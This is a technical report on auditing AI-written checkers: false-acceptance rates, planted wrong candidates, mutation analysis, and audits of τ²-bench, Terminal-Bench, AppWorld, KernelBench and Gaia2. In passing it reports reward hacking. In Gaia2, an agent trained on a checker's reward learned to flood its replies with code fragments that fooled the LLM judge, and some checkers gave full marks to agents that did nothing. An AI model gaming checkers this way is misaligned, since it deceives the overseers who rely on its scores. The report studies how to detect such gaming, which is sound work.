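# Auditing whether model-written checkers reject wrong outputs

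## Checkers, their two kinds of error, and the overseer who did not write them

A checker is code that takes an output and either accepts or rejects it. Examples include the tests that a software project runs on every change, an evaluation harness that scores an AI model's work, and a formal specification that a computer can run against a program's behaviour. Programmers used to write nearly all such code by hand, but language models now write a growing share of it, partly because checkers are scarce. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Veritas* that most real-world tasks come without a checker, and that an AI system that improves itself by trying and selecting cannot learn from such a task until someone writes one. If that checker has a flaw, the system ends up optimising its outputs to exploit it.

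Anyone who relies on a model-written checker therefore has reason to audit it, which means finding out whether it would reject wrong outputs. The overseer is the person or weaker model that must decide whether to rely on a checker written by a model more capable than the overseer.

A *candidate* is an output that someone submits to a checker, such as a program, a patch, a data file or the final state of a database. The checker judges the candidate by the evidence it leaves behind. For tasks in which an AI agent handles airline bookings, Zhang and colleagues give the checker the conversation and the state of the database before and after. If the two conflict, the checker relies on the database, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. A *reference solution* is an output that people take to be correct. An *oracle* is whatever supplies the expected result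 for judging an output, such as a written specification, a second program or a human expert.

### Two kinds of error

A checker can accept a wrong candidate, which is a false acceptance, or reject a correct one, which is a false rejection. With the letters standing for counts of candidates, the four possible cases are:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate is correct | correct acceptance (a) | false rejection (b) |
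| Candidate is wrong | false acceptance (c) | correct rejection (d) |

Each error has a rate, and each rate has its own denominator:

- false-acceptance rate = c / (c + d), the share of wrong candidates that the checker accepts
- false-rejection rate = b / (a + b), the share of correct candidates that the checker rejects

Users often care about the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which depends on both error rates and on the proportion of candidates that are wrong. For example, a checker might accept every correct candidate and 10% of wrong ones. If half of all candidates are wrong, about 9% of the outputs it accepts will be wrong. If 90% of candidates are wrong, that rises to about 47%.

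Because the two error rates have different denominators, an auditor can't infer one from the other. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark that scores a model's patch to a real software project by running the project's tests. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests, but according to *RoboBugBench* (2026), the review measured only whether tests wrongly reject a valid patch. Outside researchers later looked for wrong patches that the tests had passed and counted 345.

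The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are best avoided here, because papers use them for opposite errors, depending on which verdict they count as positive. *CodeHacker* (2026), a system that attacks programming-contest solutions and their checkers, uses "false positive" for a checker accepting an invalid output. In software testing, the positive event is usually the alarm. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines a true positive as a test that fails when it should, so a false positive is a test that fails on correct behaviour.

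### What "completeness" means

"Completeness" has the same problem. Here it means the degree to which a checker rejects wrong outputs, so a fully complete checker has no false acceptances. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) uses the word this way for postconditions, which are statements of what must hold after a piece of code has run. It counts a set of postconditions as more complete if more defective implementations violate the set while correct ones still satisfy it. In *Spec-Harness* (2026), a clause likewise fails on correctness if it rejects valid behaviour and on completeness if it admits invalid behaviour.

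Logicians use the word the other way round, and so does much of the literature on testing and proof. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) uses D for a procedure that accepts or rejects behaviour and G for the ground truth, an imaginary procedure that always gives the right answer. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything it accepts is right. It is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts everything that is right. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms in the same way, using sets of programs. A generated specification is sound if the programs that satisfy it are a subset of the correct ones, and complete if they include all the correct ones. When Philipp (2026) says in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that completeness is not a goal for his checkers, he means that they may reject some valid proofs, not that they may accept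 false ones.

Papers differ even on which kind of error a "sound" checker avoids. *Noise-Aware Testing of NISQ Quantum Programs* (2026) uses "soundness" to mean the absence of false alarms, so a procedure that accepts every run is sound in that sense but unsound in Barr's.

| Source | Term for accepting no wrong output | Term for rejecting no correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Barr and colleagues; Ye and colleagues; Philipp | soundness | completeness |
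| Zhang and Zhai; *Spec-Harness* | completeness | correctness |
| *Noise-Aware Testing of NISQ Quantum Programs* | recall (as a rate) | soundness |

### The oracle problem

Sorting candidates into the rows of the two-by-two table requires knowing which ones are correct. Software testers have struggled for decades with this difficulty, which they call the oracle problem: telling a program's desired behaviour on a given input from behaviour that may be wrong. The term "test oracle" goes back to William Howden in 1978. In that literature it often means the procedure that accepts or rejects behaviour, which this report calls a checker. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on the subject from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 are about judging behaviour against a formal specification, which most testers in industry don't have, and only 56 are about having no automatic oracle at all. Barr and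 colleagues add that the ground truth G is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Suppose it returns "false" for 1900. To judge that answer, the tester must already know that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. That rule is easy to look up, but for most real programs nobody has the answers in advance, and working them out by hand is laborious. Language models have made it easy to produce something that looks like an oracle, but just over half of the systems in the paper's review judge outputs without a specification.

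In the 2015 survey, a person judges the output when no automatic method is available. This works only if the person can tell whether the output is correct, which an overseer weaker than the checker's author often can't do.

### What the overseer is up against

Philipp starts from the observation that coding agents now generate code faster than people can review it. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, conclude that human control has to shift from the code to the evidence about it.

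The overseer may also be unable to solve the task that the checker is for. This doesn't always prevent them from judging the checker, since recognising a good answer is often easier than finding one. *Solvita* (2026) has a model write checkers for programming contests, using a prompt which states that verifying a solution is far easier than computing it. That is true for some tasks. For example, a person who could never factorise a large number can still multiply two factors together. But the claim applies to running a good checker, and knowing which conditions the checker has to test can take as much understanding of the task as solving it.

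The third difficulty is that omissions are harder to spot than wrong lines of code, because a missing requirement leaves no trace in the code and a reader notices it only if they know the requirement from another source. Sion and April give an example from a study in which a model built small web services and wrote its own tests for them. One service let clients attach a key to a payment request so that a retry would not create a second payment, and the specification tied each key to the user, not to the login session. The model's code got this right in every run, but its tests never checked it. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the key to the session, all of the model's tests still passed. A reviewer could have agreed with every line of those tests and missed the gap, and the correctness of the program would, if anything, have reassured them.

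The author of a checker cannot always know what it is missing, either. Zhang and colleagues note that a coding agent normally finds its mistakes by running tests, but the candidates a checker will judge do not exist yet when the agent writes it. Some requirements are also absent from the task description. For example, a request to handle a refund may omit the need to ask the customer for confirmation first, because that requirement is in company policy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, however, the generated checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct work, so an overseer cannot look only for omissions.

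### A checker for sorting

Sorting a list of numbers is a task on which everyone can see the right answer, which makes it a convenient place to watch an omission at work. Suppose a model has written this checker, where `inp` is the list to sort and `out` is the candidate:

```
def check(inp, out):
    if len(out) != len(inp):
        return False
    for i in range(len(out) - 1):
        if out[i] > out[i + 1]:
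            return False
    return True
```

The checker tests that the output has the right length and that no number is larger than the one after it. For the input [3,1,2], it accepts the correct output, [1,2,3]. If the overseer submits [1,1,1] instead, the length is still 3, and the loop compares 1 with 1 twice and finds nothing out of order, so the checker returns `True`. The overseer then has an *executed counterexample*, which is a concrete wrong output that the real checker ran on and accepted.

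Nothing in the code is mistaken, since a sorted list really must have the right length and be in order. What the checker lacks is the requirement that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with every number appearing as often as it did before. One more test supplies it:

```
    if Counter(out) != Counter(inp):
        return False
```

`Counter` tallies how often each value occurs. The input holds one 1, one 2 and one 3, while the candidate holds three 1s, so the repaired checker rejects it. (The length test is now redundant, because lists with equal tallies have equal lengths.)

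The omission is easy to make. *A Tutorial on Using Dafny to Construct Verified Software* (2017), which teaches a programming language with built-in proof, first specifies only that a sorting routine's output is in order, and later adds that it must be a rearrangement of the input. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) reports a similar gap in an earlier Java program for checking a computer-generated proof about sorting networks. The program read supposed rearrangements from a log file without checking that they were rearrangements, which does harm only if the log is faulty. Model-written specifications can have such gaps too. One task in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) asks for the best rectangle with side lengths from the input, but one model's specification tested only that the output consisted of two pairs of equal values.

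The missing test can also take more computation than the others, which gives an author some reason to skip it. Checking the order only requires comparing neighbouring numbers. *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (2017), which deals with data spread over many machines, describes a shortcut for checking that the output is a rearrangement of the input. The checker passes every number through a random hash function, adds up the results for the input and the output separately, and compares the two sums. The sums always agree if the output is a rearrangement; otherwise they agree with probability 1/H, where H is the number of values the hash can take. Repeating the check k times independently reduces this to 1/Hᵏ. Unlike most checkers, this one has a false-acceptance rate that its author can state in advance, provided the hash function is as random as the calculation assumes.

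Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing, is a common measure of how thoroughly code has been tested. Three candidates are enough to give the faulty sorting checker 100% coverage. [1,2] triggers the first `return False`, [3,1,2] triggers the second, and [1,2,3] reaches `return True`. The checker judges all three correctly, but it still lacks the line that should compare the two tallies. Coverage can't reveal this omission because it counts only lines that exist. Coverage of the program under test misleads in a similar way. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) describes a parser whose tests ran 83% of its statements without checking any property of the results.

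The formulas give a better picture, but their results depend on the pool of candidates. Consider all 27 lists of three numbers between 1 and 3 as candidates for the input [3,1,2], of which one is correct and 26 are wrong. Ten of the 27 are in order, including the correct one, so the faulty checker accepts nine wrong lists and its false-acceptance rate is 9/26, or about 35%. Now suppose an auditor tests it only with the wrong outputs that first come to mind for sorting, which are the right numbers in the wrong order, such as [2,1,3]. There are five such lists, and the checker rejects all of them, so the measured rate is zero.

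An audit needs correct outputs too, however well its wrong ones are chosen. A checker that always returns `False` rejects [1,1,1] and each of the other 25 wrong lists, so it passes any audit made only of wrong outputs with a false-acceptance rate of zero. But it also rejects the correct list, [1,2,3], so its false-rejection rate is 100%. A checker that always returns `True` has the two rates reversed. A checker that ignores the candidate and accepts at random with probability p has a false-acceptance rate of p and a false-rejection rate of 1 − p. These rates always add up to 1, so a checker is informative only if its two rates add up to less than 1.

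An audit therefore needs correct candidates as well, and on many tasks one reference solution is not enough. If the task is to sort people by age, two people of the same age may appear in either order, and a checker that compares the output with a single stored answer will reject the other correct order. A *correct variant* is a correct candidate that differs from the reference solution. A *near-miss* is a wrong candidate made by slightly changing a correct one, such as [1,2,2] from [1,2,3].

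An overseer can look for omissions in several ways without spotting them in the code. The most direct is to run the checker on outputs known to be wrong, mixed with correct ones. Mutation analysis makes small deliberate changes to a program or an output and counts how many of the altered versions the checker rejects. The overseer can also commission several independently written checkers, run them on the same candidates and examine every disagreement. Another option is to have a person or a model search for wrong outputs that pass. For some tasks, the checker's author can supply a machine-checked proof that every output the checker accepts has a stated property, but the overseer must still judge whether that property is the right one.

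## Feeding the checker outputs known to be wrong

An overseer who tests a checker on known outputs needs the correct verdict for each one. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on training agents to operate a computer through its screen, distinguishes this test from a trial in which an agent attempts the task, which shows whether the agent can do it. To test the checker, the developers prepare outcomes whose correct verdicts follow from the request and the starting data, then see whether the checker returns those verdicts.

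An overseer who has a reference solution can make most of these wrong outputs by changing it. But if the model that wrote the checker also wrote the reference, both may be based on the same misreading of the task, and then every output made from the reference will be too.

### Building candidates from a reference solution

Some tasks come with a reference solution in the form of a patch or a list of actions, and Zhang and colleagues edit these directly. Suppose an airline customer wants to cancel one reservation and book another flight with one bag. The reference solution makes three calls: it looks up the customer, cancels the old reservation and books the new flight. An auditor can derive these candidates from it:

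| Candidate | In the airline example | Right verdict | What the opposite verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | All three calls | Accept | The checker is too strict, or the test environment is broken |
| Empty attempt | No calls | Reject | The checker doesn't test whether the agent did anything |
| Near-miss, one step removed | No cancellation | Reject | The checker has no test for that step |
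| Near-miss, one argument shifted | Two bags, not one | Reject | The checker doesn't compare that value |
| Correct variant | An extra lookup of the customer | Accept | The checker tests how the agent worked, not what it achieved |

Other tasks come with a script that does the work inside a container (an isolated copy of a computer's files and programs), and the checker examines the files left afterward. For these tasks, Zhang and colleagues ran only the first three quarters of the script, or left out the last line that did anything. They also ran the whole script and then damaged one output file. Depending on the type of file, they multiplied its first number by 1.1, removed a field or record, cut the file to 90% of its size, emptied it, or changed a comparison in program code from `>=` to `>`.

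These operations need no understanding of the task, which suits an overseer weaker than the checker's author, but they are imprecise. A more precise method is to read the checker's source, list each boundary it draws between right and wrong, and write one near-miss just across each boundary and one correct variant just inside it. Zhang and colleagues had a language model do this for some of their audits.

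### Checking the candidates first

A deliberately damaged candidate isn't necessarily wrong. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, Zhang and colleagues made 133 candidates by cutting scripts short or damaging files, and the official tests accepted 44 of them. The researchers examined these 44 and found that 34 met every requirement of the task. In 15 cases the change had made no difference, for instance because the missing line only printed a message. The remaining 10 were false acceptances. If the 89 rejected candidates were all wrong, the false-acceptance rate was 10/99, or about 10%, whereas counting every damaged candidate as wrong would give about 33%. On TB-Science, a similar benchmark of scientific computing, 41 of the 46 accepted candidates were correct.

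To avoid blaming a checker for a bad candidate, Zhang and colleagues set five conditions, which they call gates:

1. The checker accepts the reference solution in the auditor's own environment.
2. The set includes candidates that the checker accepts and candidates that it rejects. A checker that always gives the same verdict fails here.
3. If the auditor deletes one check from the checker, at least one candidate exposes the deletion.
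4. A person examines every candidate whose verdict contradicts its intended label, and decides whether the candidate or the checker is at fault. Nobody may simply drop the candidate.
5. Three runs give the same verdicts.

The gate that deletes a check is easiest to follow on the sorting checker. The repaired checker tests the output's length, its order, and whether its numbers match those in the input [3,1,2]. Suppose the auditor tries it on the correct list [1,2,3], an empty list and the shuffled list [2,1,3]. All three verdicts are right, but they stay the same if the auditor deletes the comparison of numbers, so these lists can't be used to test whether that comparison works. Adding [1,1,1] makes the test possible, because the full checker rejects it and the checker without the comparison accepts it. The gate can also raise a false alarm when a check is redundant, as the length test is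 here, because deleting it doesn't change the verdict on any candidate.

This gate tests whether the candidates exercise the checks the author wrote, so it can't reveal a check the author left out. The original sorting checker, which did not compare the output's numbers with the input's, passes the gate with just [1,2,3], [1,2] and [2,1,3]. Deleting the length test lets [1,2] through, and deleting the order test lets [2,1,3] through, so the candidates cover both existing checks.

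Zhang and colleagues ran all five gates on τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, and on SWE-bench Verified, a screened selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks. They left out the deletion test and the repeated runs on the two benchmarks with scripts. They had to discard 33 of 66 tasks on Terminal-Bench, mostly because the reference solution failed its own tests on their machines. They attribute such failures to the environment, not the checker. They call a task that passes the gates "certified", meaning that its checker can separate the candidates they built, but not necessarily every candidate an agent could produce.

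### What the official checkers accepted

The same candidates show how well the benchmarks' own checkers work. On τ²-bench, the official checker can compare the final database with the reference solution's, look for expected calls, and search the agent's messages for required information. On 89 of 146 airline and banking tasks, the checker accepted the reference and the correct variants and rejected the empty attempt and every near-miss, which Zhang and colleagues call full power. On another 33 tasks, it rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near-miss. It caught an average of 53% of the near-misses on these 33 tasks, so an agent that skipped one required step would still pass about half the time.

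On the remaining 24 tasks, all from the airline domain, the reference solution doesn't change the database, so an empty attempt passes the comparison. For 23 of these tasks the checker tests nothing else, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. The checker accepted every correct variant on all 146 tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers dropped one added line from the reference patch, and the tests rejected the damaged patch on every certified task for which they could build one. But an earlier audit, which Zhang and colleagues cite, had found tests that accepted wrong patches on 26 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A missing line is often a crude fault, so a checker that catches it may still miss subtler ones.

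DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, has the strongest official checkers that Zhang and colleagues examined. Programmers wrote them by hand to accept any implementation that provides the requested behaviour. The researchers removed one hunk (a block of changed lines) at a time from each reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still received full marks. Removing single lines instead raised the count to 50, but on at least 18 of those tasks the line was a comment or documentation, so the researchers report only the figure for hunks.

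For Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate checking program for each task, a language model read the source of 82 checkers, about 43,000 lines, and reported 723 suspected defects. A second model tried to refute each one and counted any doubt as a refutation, which left 158. Zhang and colleagues could turn 70 of these into concrete candidate outputs and run them on the real checker. They confirmed 36 defects and refuted 2. Another 31 tests were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks, and one failed to run.

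The confirmed defects affect 27 of the 82 tasks. Including defects that the second model did not reject but nobody confirmed by execution would raise the figure to 62. An overseer who asks a model to review a checker should expect a similar gap between the defects the model reports and those anyone can demonstrate. The first model rarely invented code. Most of the rejected reports described intended behaviour or exaggerated a real flaw.

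Some of the defects let badly wrong outputs pass. One checker for a data-processing task compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks to an output that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Another searches a statistical script for five text patterns, and a single line of code that never runs can satisfy all of them. That checker accepted a solution whose survival times were random numbers. Of the 158 surviving reports, 91 describe a checker that is too lenient and 29 one that is too strict.

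MCP-Atlas shows why the repeated runs matter. A language model judges the answers to its 500 tasks by comparing each answer with a list of facts. When given the same input twice, with randomness turned off, the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but on 100 tasks it rejected values that were 4% off, and on 40 it accepted values that were 6% off.

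### How model-written checkers compare

Once they had certified the official verdicts, Zhang and colleagues used them to grade checkers written by models. The simplest measure would be the share of candidates on which the two verdicts agree, but that can flatter a useless checker. On Terminal-Bench the certified set has 189 candidates, of which 67 are acceptable and 122 are not, so a checker that rejects everything agrees with the official verdict 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

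κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = p_V · p_L + (1 − p_V)(1 − p_L)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, p_V is the share of candidates that the model-written checker accepts, and p_L is the share that the official checker accepts. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is calculated from p_V and p_L. For the checker that rejects everything, p_V is 0, so p_e is 65%, the same as p_o, and κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value. The figures below are for κ*, a stricter version that counts a missing verdict as wrong, so it also penalises a model that fails to deliver a working checker.

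Zhang and colleagues used the same model throughout, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and varied the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. They compared seven existing harnesses with their own, Veritas. Veritas gives the model a description of the evidence the checker will see, a searchable library of domain rules, and nine short principles for writing checkers.

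| Benchmark | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench | −0.04 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science | −0.20 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The spread among the seven is much larger than Veritas's lead over the best of them, so an overseer can't tell much from a model's name about how good its checkers are. One harness, pi, had the highest agreement on Terminal-Bench when counting only the candidates it judged (0.67), but it gave no verdict on 67 of the 189, so its κ* was only 0.05.

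Veritas's lead is less certain. Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration once, apart from a few repeats, and two runs of the same plain harness on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, more than Veritas's lead on that benchmark. With other models in place of GLM-5.2, Veritas beat the vendor's own harness for Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lost to it for GPT-5.6-sol on the three benchmarks with enough checkers to compare.

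On Terminal-Bench, the model-written checkers failed mostly by rejecting correct work. Veritas's checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. They rejected 97% of the empty attempts and 89% of the cut or damaged candidates that the official tests also rejected. The official checkers more often made the opposite mistake, accepting wrong work. The experiment's design may explain part of this contrast. In every harness, if a model's checker accepted a candidate known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the model had one chance to rewrite the checker. The model had no reference solution, so it could not run a matching test on correct work.

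Four cases that the paper examines in detail show how each kind of candidate finds its own kind of error:

- The empty attempt: one task asks for a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals, and starts with a placeholder that always answers "the centre". A plain harness's checker tried the program only on signals from an undamaged plate, where any point counted as a valid answer, so it accepted the placeholder. Veritas's checker simulated damage at three known points and rejected it.
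- A near-miss: a bank's agent must verify a customer's identity and log the verification. The near-miss was a run without the logging step. A plain harness's checker accepted it because the conversation contained a date of birth.
- A correct run: an airline customer was entitled to one free bag. The checker's author had looked through existing bookings in the same fare class, found no bags in any of them, and concluded that the allowance was zero. The checker then rejected the correct booking.
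- The reference solution: a task about proteins has one exact answer, which the models writing the checkers couldn't work out. Two of them guessed, and their checkers rejected the only correct candidate.

An audit that used only wrong outputs would miss the last two errors. During the development of Veritas, the researchers tried having the harness test its own checkers on synthetic wrong candidates, but no such change passed their rule for adopting improvements. This may be because the checkers erred mainly by being too strict, and testing on more wrong candidates reveals few mistakes of that kind.

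Fixing a checker's leniency can make it too strict. Without its nine principles, Veritas wrote more assertions on τ²-bench and rejected more correct runs. Its κ* fell from 0.79 to 0.25, below the 0.56 of the plain harness it builds on.

Most of the candidates behind these figures are artificial, and Zhang and colleagues warn that real attempts by agents may be harder to judge. They also treat the official verdict as correct, so where an official checker is still too lenient, a model-written checker that is rightly stricter gets a lower score.

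### Changes nobody asked for

The near-misses so far leave something out or get a value wrong. An agent can also do everything the user asked but make other changes too. Computer scientists call the requirement that nothing else change a frame condition. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether two widely used benchmarks enforce it. AppWorld has agents operate simulated everyday apps, and WorkArena has them fill in forms and place orders in ServiceNow, a business software platform.

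One AppWorld task asks the agent to request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last call, which sent a fourth request to a coworker who already had one, and the official tests accepted the result. The tests match each new request to an expected share by its recipient, so the duplicate matches the same share as the original, and no test counts the requests.

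Abrich repeated the final call in 48 tasks, three from each of 16 templates, and the tests accepted 39 of the results. In 33 of these cases, AppWorld's counters of database changes showed no additional change. Abrich calls those cases unconfirmed because the counters don't show what values were stored. Only the other six are confirmed false acceptances, and they come from two templates, the dinner task and a task that adds songs to a queue. Adding one assertion per template to count the new records was enough to reject all six while still accepting the correct runs.

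WorkArena does have a test for unrequested changes. A script in the web page sets a flag if the agent alters a field outside the task, and the checker reads the flag. But submitting the form loads a new page, and the flag usually disappears with the old one. Abrich compared correct runs with runs that also filled in an extra field. In all 36 pairs that ran properly, the checker accepted both. (Another 48 pairs failed for technical reasons and count neither way.)

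Calling the checker after every field helped only partly. The checker then caught an extra field that the agent filled first, but missed all eight text or reference fields (reference fields link to another record) that the agent filled last, just before submitting. A repaired copy of the checker that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted all 12 correct ones.

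The same checkers did well against ordinary mistakes. They rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and the mistakes in the other nine were harmless because the form's default value was already correct. Abrich also gave each checker correct runs of a different task, which are easy to get and almost certainly wrong for the task being checked. In 118 cases the two tasks differed in only one parameter, such as an amount or a recipient, and the checkers rejected all 118.

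Abrich also describes an audit by Sun that edited the final state directly and found a similar pattern. The official checkers of τ²-bench, AppWorld and ToolSandbox (a tool-use benchmark) rejected 100 of 110 harmful edits. The ten they missed were all in ToolSandbox and changed data outside the task.

Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checkers' code, so the contrast between omissions and extra changes partly reflects where Abrich looked, as the paper acknowledges. The counts also don't give a general error rate, because tasks from the same template nearly always get the same verdict. An earlier version of the paper counted nine more WorkArena runs as confirmed false acceptances, but Abrich dropped them after noticing that the audit's own test program had been overwriting the serial number that the checker expected.

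Abrich looked at 249 published AppWorld runs in which an agent created a payment request. In 29 of them the agent sent the same request call twice, but all 29 had failed the official tests, so none had gained from the loophole. In *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, Gao and Zhou audited recorded runs and found that the evidence fully supported AppWorld's score of 73.3% on their sample. That result is compatible with the loophole, because recorded runs only show whether a checker has been wrong about the agents people have tried so far. Planted outputs show what it would accept from some other agent, which matters more if developers train on its verdicts. Abrich identifies three training methods that use the dinner task, and all three would reward the duplicate as highly as the correct run.

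### Faults hidden by tolerances and test inputs

Some checkers run a program on test inputs and compare the results with those of a reference. These checkers can also miss a fault because the inputs never trigger it or because the comparison is too loose to detect it. The checker in KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics processors), runs a kernel on a few random inputs and allows a margin of error because correct kernels can round numbers differently.

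Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Measuring the Checker* where the checker's error margin is larger than the answer. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. One task applies it to 393,216 numbers, so the average share is about 0.0000025. The checker accepts any result within 0.01, about four thousand times the average share, so it accepts a kernel that returns only zeros. The choice of inputs hides other faults. The official inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so the checker can't detect a kernel that omits a step replacing negative numbers with zero, and more random inputs from the same range wouldn't help.

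To measure how common such gaps are, Du and colleagues planted small faults in correct kernels for 188 tasks, a form of mutation analysis. They counted a faulty kernel only if they had found a valid input on which it demonstrably gave a wrong result, which left 7,384 of the original 10,303. The official checker missed 16.9% of them. The rate depends heavily on the kind of fault:

| Kind of fault | Share missed |
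|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as + changed to − | 8.7% |
| Indexing, such as reading along the wrong axis | 14.4% |
| Boundary, such as skipping the last few elements | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation, such as not waiting for parallel work to finish | 27.8% |
| Precision, such as adding up in a less exact number format | 78.6% |

An auditor who planted only arithmetic faults, the easiest kind to think of, would have concluded that the checker catches more than 90% of faults.

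Harsher inputs and tighter margins can also make a checker reject correct kernels. Du and colleagues rebuilt a published recipe that tests kernels on numbers of widely varying size, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times, because rounding differences between two correct kernels can grow beyond the margin. They therefore discard any input on which a known correct kernel fails. Choosing inputs by the faults they expose worked better than adding more inputs. Two inputs per task chosen this way caught 98.0% of the faults, and 94.8% of faults not used to choose them, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs.

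Planted errors can also reveal that a checker misses every error of a certain kind. Abrich cites an audit of MathConstruct, a benchmark that asks for mathematical objects with stated properties, in which the official checkers accepted all 127 invalid objects that the auditors were able to test them with.

### Planted candidates and real attempts

Developers can use these methods on their own checkers. Gaia2 is a benchmark for agents that run errands in a simulated phone. Its checker compares every action that changes something with a list of expected actions. It requires an exact match for items such as the ID of the email being replied to, and uses a language model to judge the wording of messages. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) edited the expected actions, sometimes in ways that should leave the run correct and sometimes in ways that should make it wrong, and looked at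 whether the verdict changed accordingly. They had already described the same tests in *ARE* (2025), the paper on the underlying platform. They found the tests useful for quick checks during development, but note that they catch only behaviour the team had anticipated, and that a real agent might never produce the edited runs.

They therefore also hand-labelled 450 runs by real agents. The Gaia2 checker agreed with the labels on 98% of the runs. Of the runs it accepted, 99% were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct ones. For comparison, they gave the same language model all the agent's actions and the criteria in one prompt and asked for a verdict. This simpler checker agreed with the labels on 72% of the runs, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct. These figures imply that the simpler checker accepted roughly a third of the wrong runs, while the Gaia2 checker accepted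 fewer than 1%.

Froger and colleagues found a failure that nobody had planted in an earlier version of the Gaia2 checker when they trained an agent with the checker's verdicts as its reward. The agent learned to fill its final message with tangled fragments of code. The message contained no answer, but it overwhelmed the language model that judged the wording, and the checker accepted it. The developers added a check on message style, which stopped the exploit in later training runs.

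## Mutation analysis of test suites

A test suite checks programs, and a tool can generate thousands of slightly wrong versions of a program. Mutation analysis scores the suite by how many of these versions it rejects. The overseer doesn't have to think of the faults or read the tests closely, which helps if a more capable model wrote the tests.

### The procedure and the score

1. Run the test suite on the original program, which people believe to be correct. Every test must pass, because a test that already fails can't show that a later change did any harm.
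2. Make many copies of the program with one small change each, such as `+` to `-`, `>` to `>=`, or a deleted line. Each copy is a mutant.
3. Run the suite on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. If all the tests pass, the mutant has survived.
4. Examine the survivors. Some are equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every input, so no correct test can kill them. Each of the others is an executed counterexample, a wrong program that the suite accepted.

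The result is the mutation score:

mutation score = K / (M − E)

K is the number of mutants killed, M the number that compile and run, and E the number that are equivalent. On this pool of wrong programs, the score is one minus the false-acceptance rate.

As an example, suppose a bus company caps what a passenger pays in a day. This function takes the amount spent so far, the fare and the cap, and returns the new daily total and the charge for this trip:

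```
def pay(spent, fare, cap):
    total = spent + fare
    if total > cap:
        total = cap
    return total, total - spent

def test_below_cap():
    total, charged = pay(2, 3, 10)
    assert total == 5

def test_above_cap():
    total, charged = pay(8, 3, 10)
    assert total == 10
```

| Mutant | Result |
|---|---|
| `spent + fare` becomes `spent - fare` | Killed: the first total is −1 |
| `total > cap` becomes `total < cap` | Killed: the first total is 10 |
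| `total = cap` becomes `total = 0` | Killed: the second total is 0 |
| `total - spent` becomes `total + spent` | Survives |
| `total > cap` becomes `total >= cap` | Survives, but is equivalent |

The last mutant differs from the original only when the total equals the cap, and then it replaces the total with the same number, so no test can kill it. The suite kills three of the four mutants that a test could kill, so the score is 3 / (5 − 1), or 75%.

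The fourth mutant charges the passenger 7 instead of 3 for the first trip. It survives because neither test checks `charged`. Adding `assert charged == 3` to the first test kills it and raises the score to 100%. Line coverage would not have revealed the gap, since the two original tests already run every line.

Even a mutation score of 100% shows only that the tests detect changes to the program's current behavior. If the fare rules exempt airport buses from the cap but the program doesn't implement the exemption, there is no line about airport buses to mutate, and tests that also omit the exemption can still score 100%.

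Step 1 also gives weak protection against tests that are too strict, because it tries them on only one correct program. A test that compared the program's source code with a stored copy would kill every mutant, including the equivalent one. An auditor should therefore keep equivalent mutants, because they are correct variants and a suite that rejects one has made a false rejection.

*QTestBench* (Terki, Innan and colleagues, 2026) scores model-written tests for quantum programs by multiplying the share of correct programs that the tests accept by the share of wrong ones that they reject. A suite that fails to run scores zero. The best of five models scored 0.71 on one set of tasks and 0.34 on the other, although nearly all the suites ran. One suite never ran the submitted program on the official inputs, so it accepted wrong answers. Another used a numerical tolerance so tight that it rejected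 a human's correct solution.

Researchers also use mutants to grade formal specifications, and they mutate a checker's own code to see whether a proof about the checker still succeeds.

### Do small changes stand in for real faults?

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward made the case for mutation analysis in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). The method rests on two assumptions. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write programs that are close to correct, so their mistakes tend to be small. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests that catch all small errors will also catch most larger ones, since a large error usually disturbs some of the same results.

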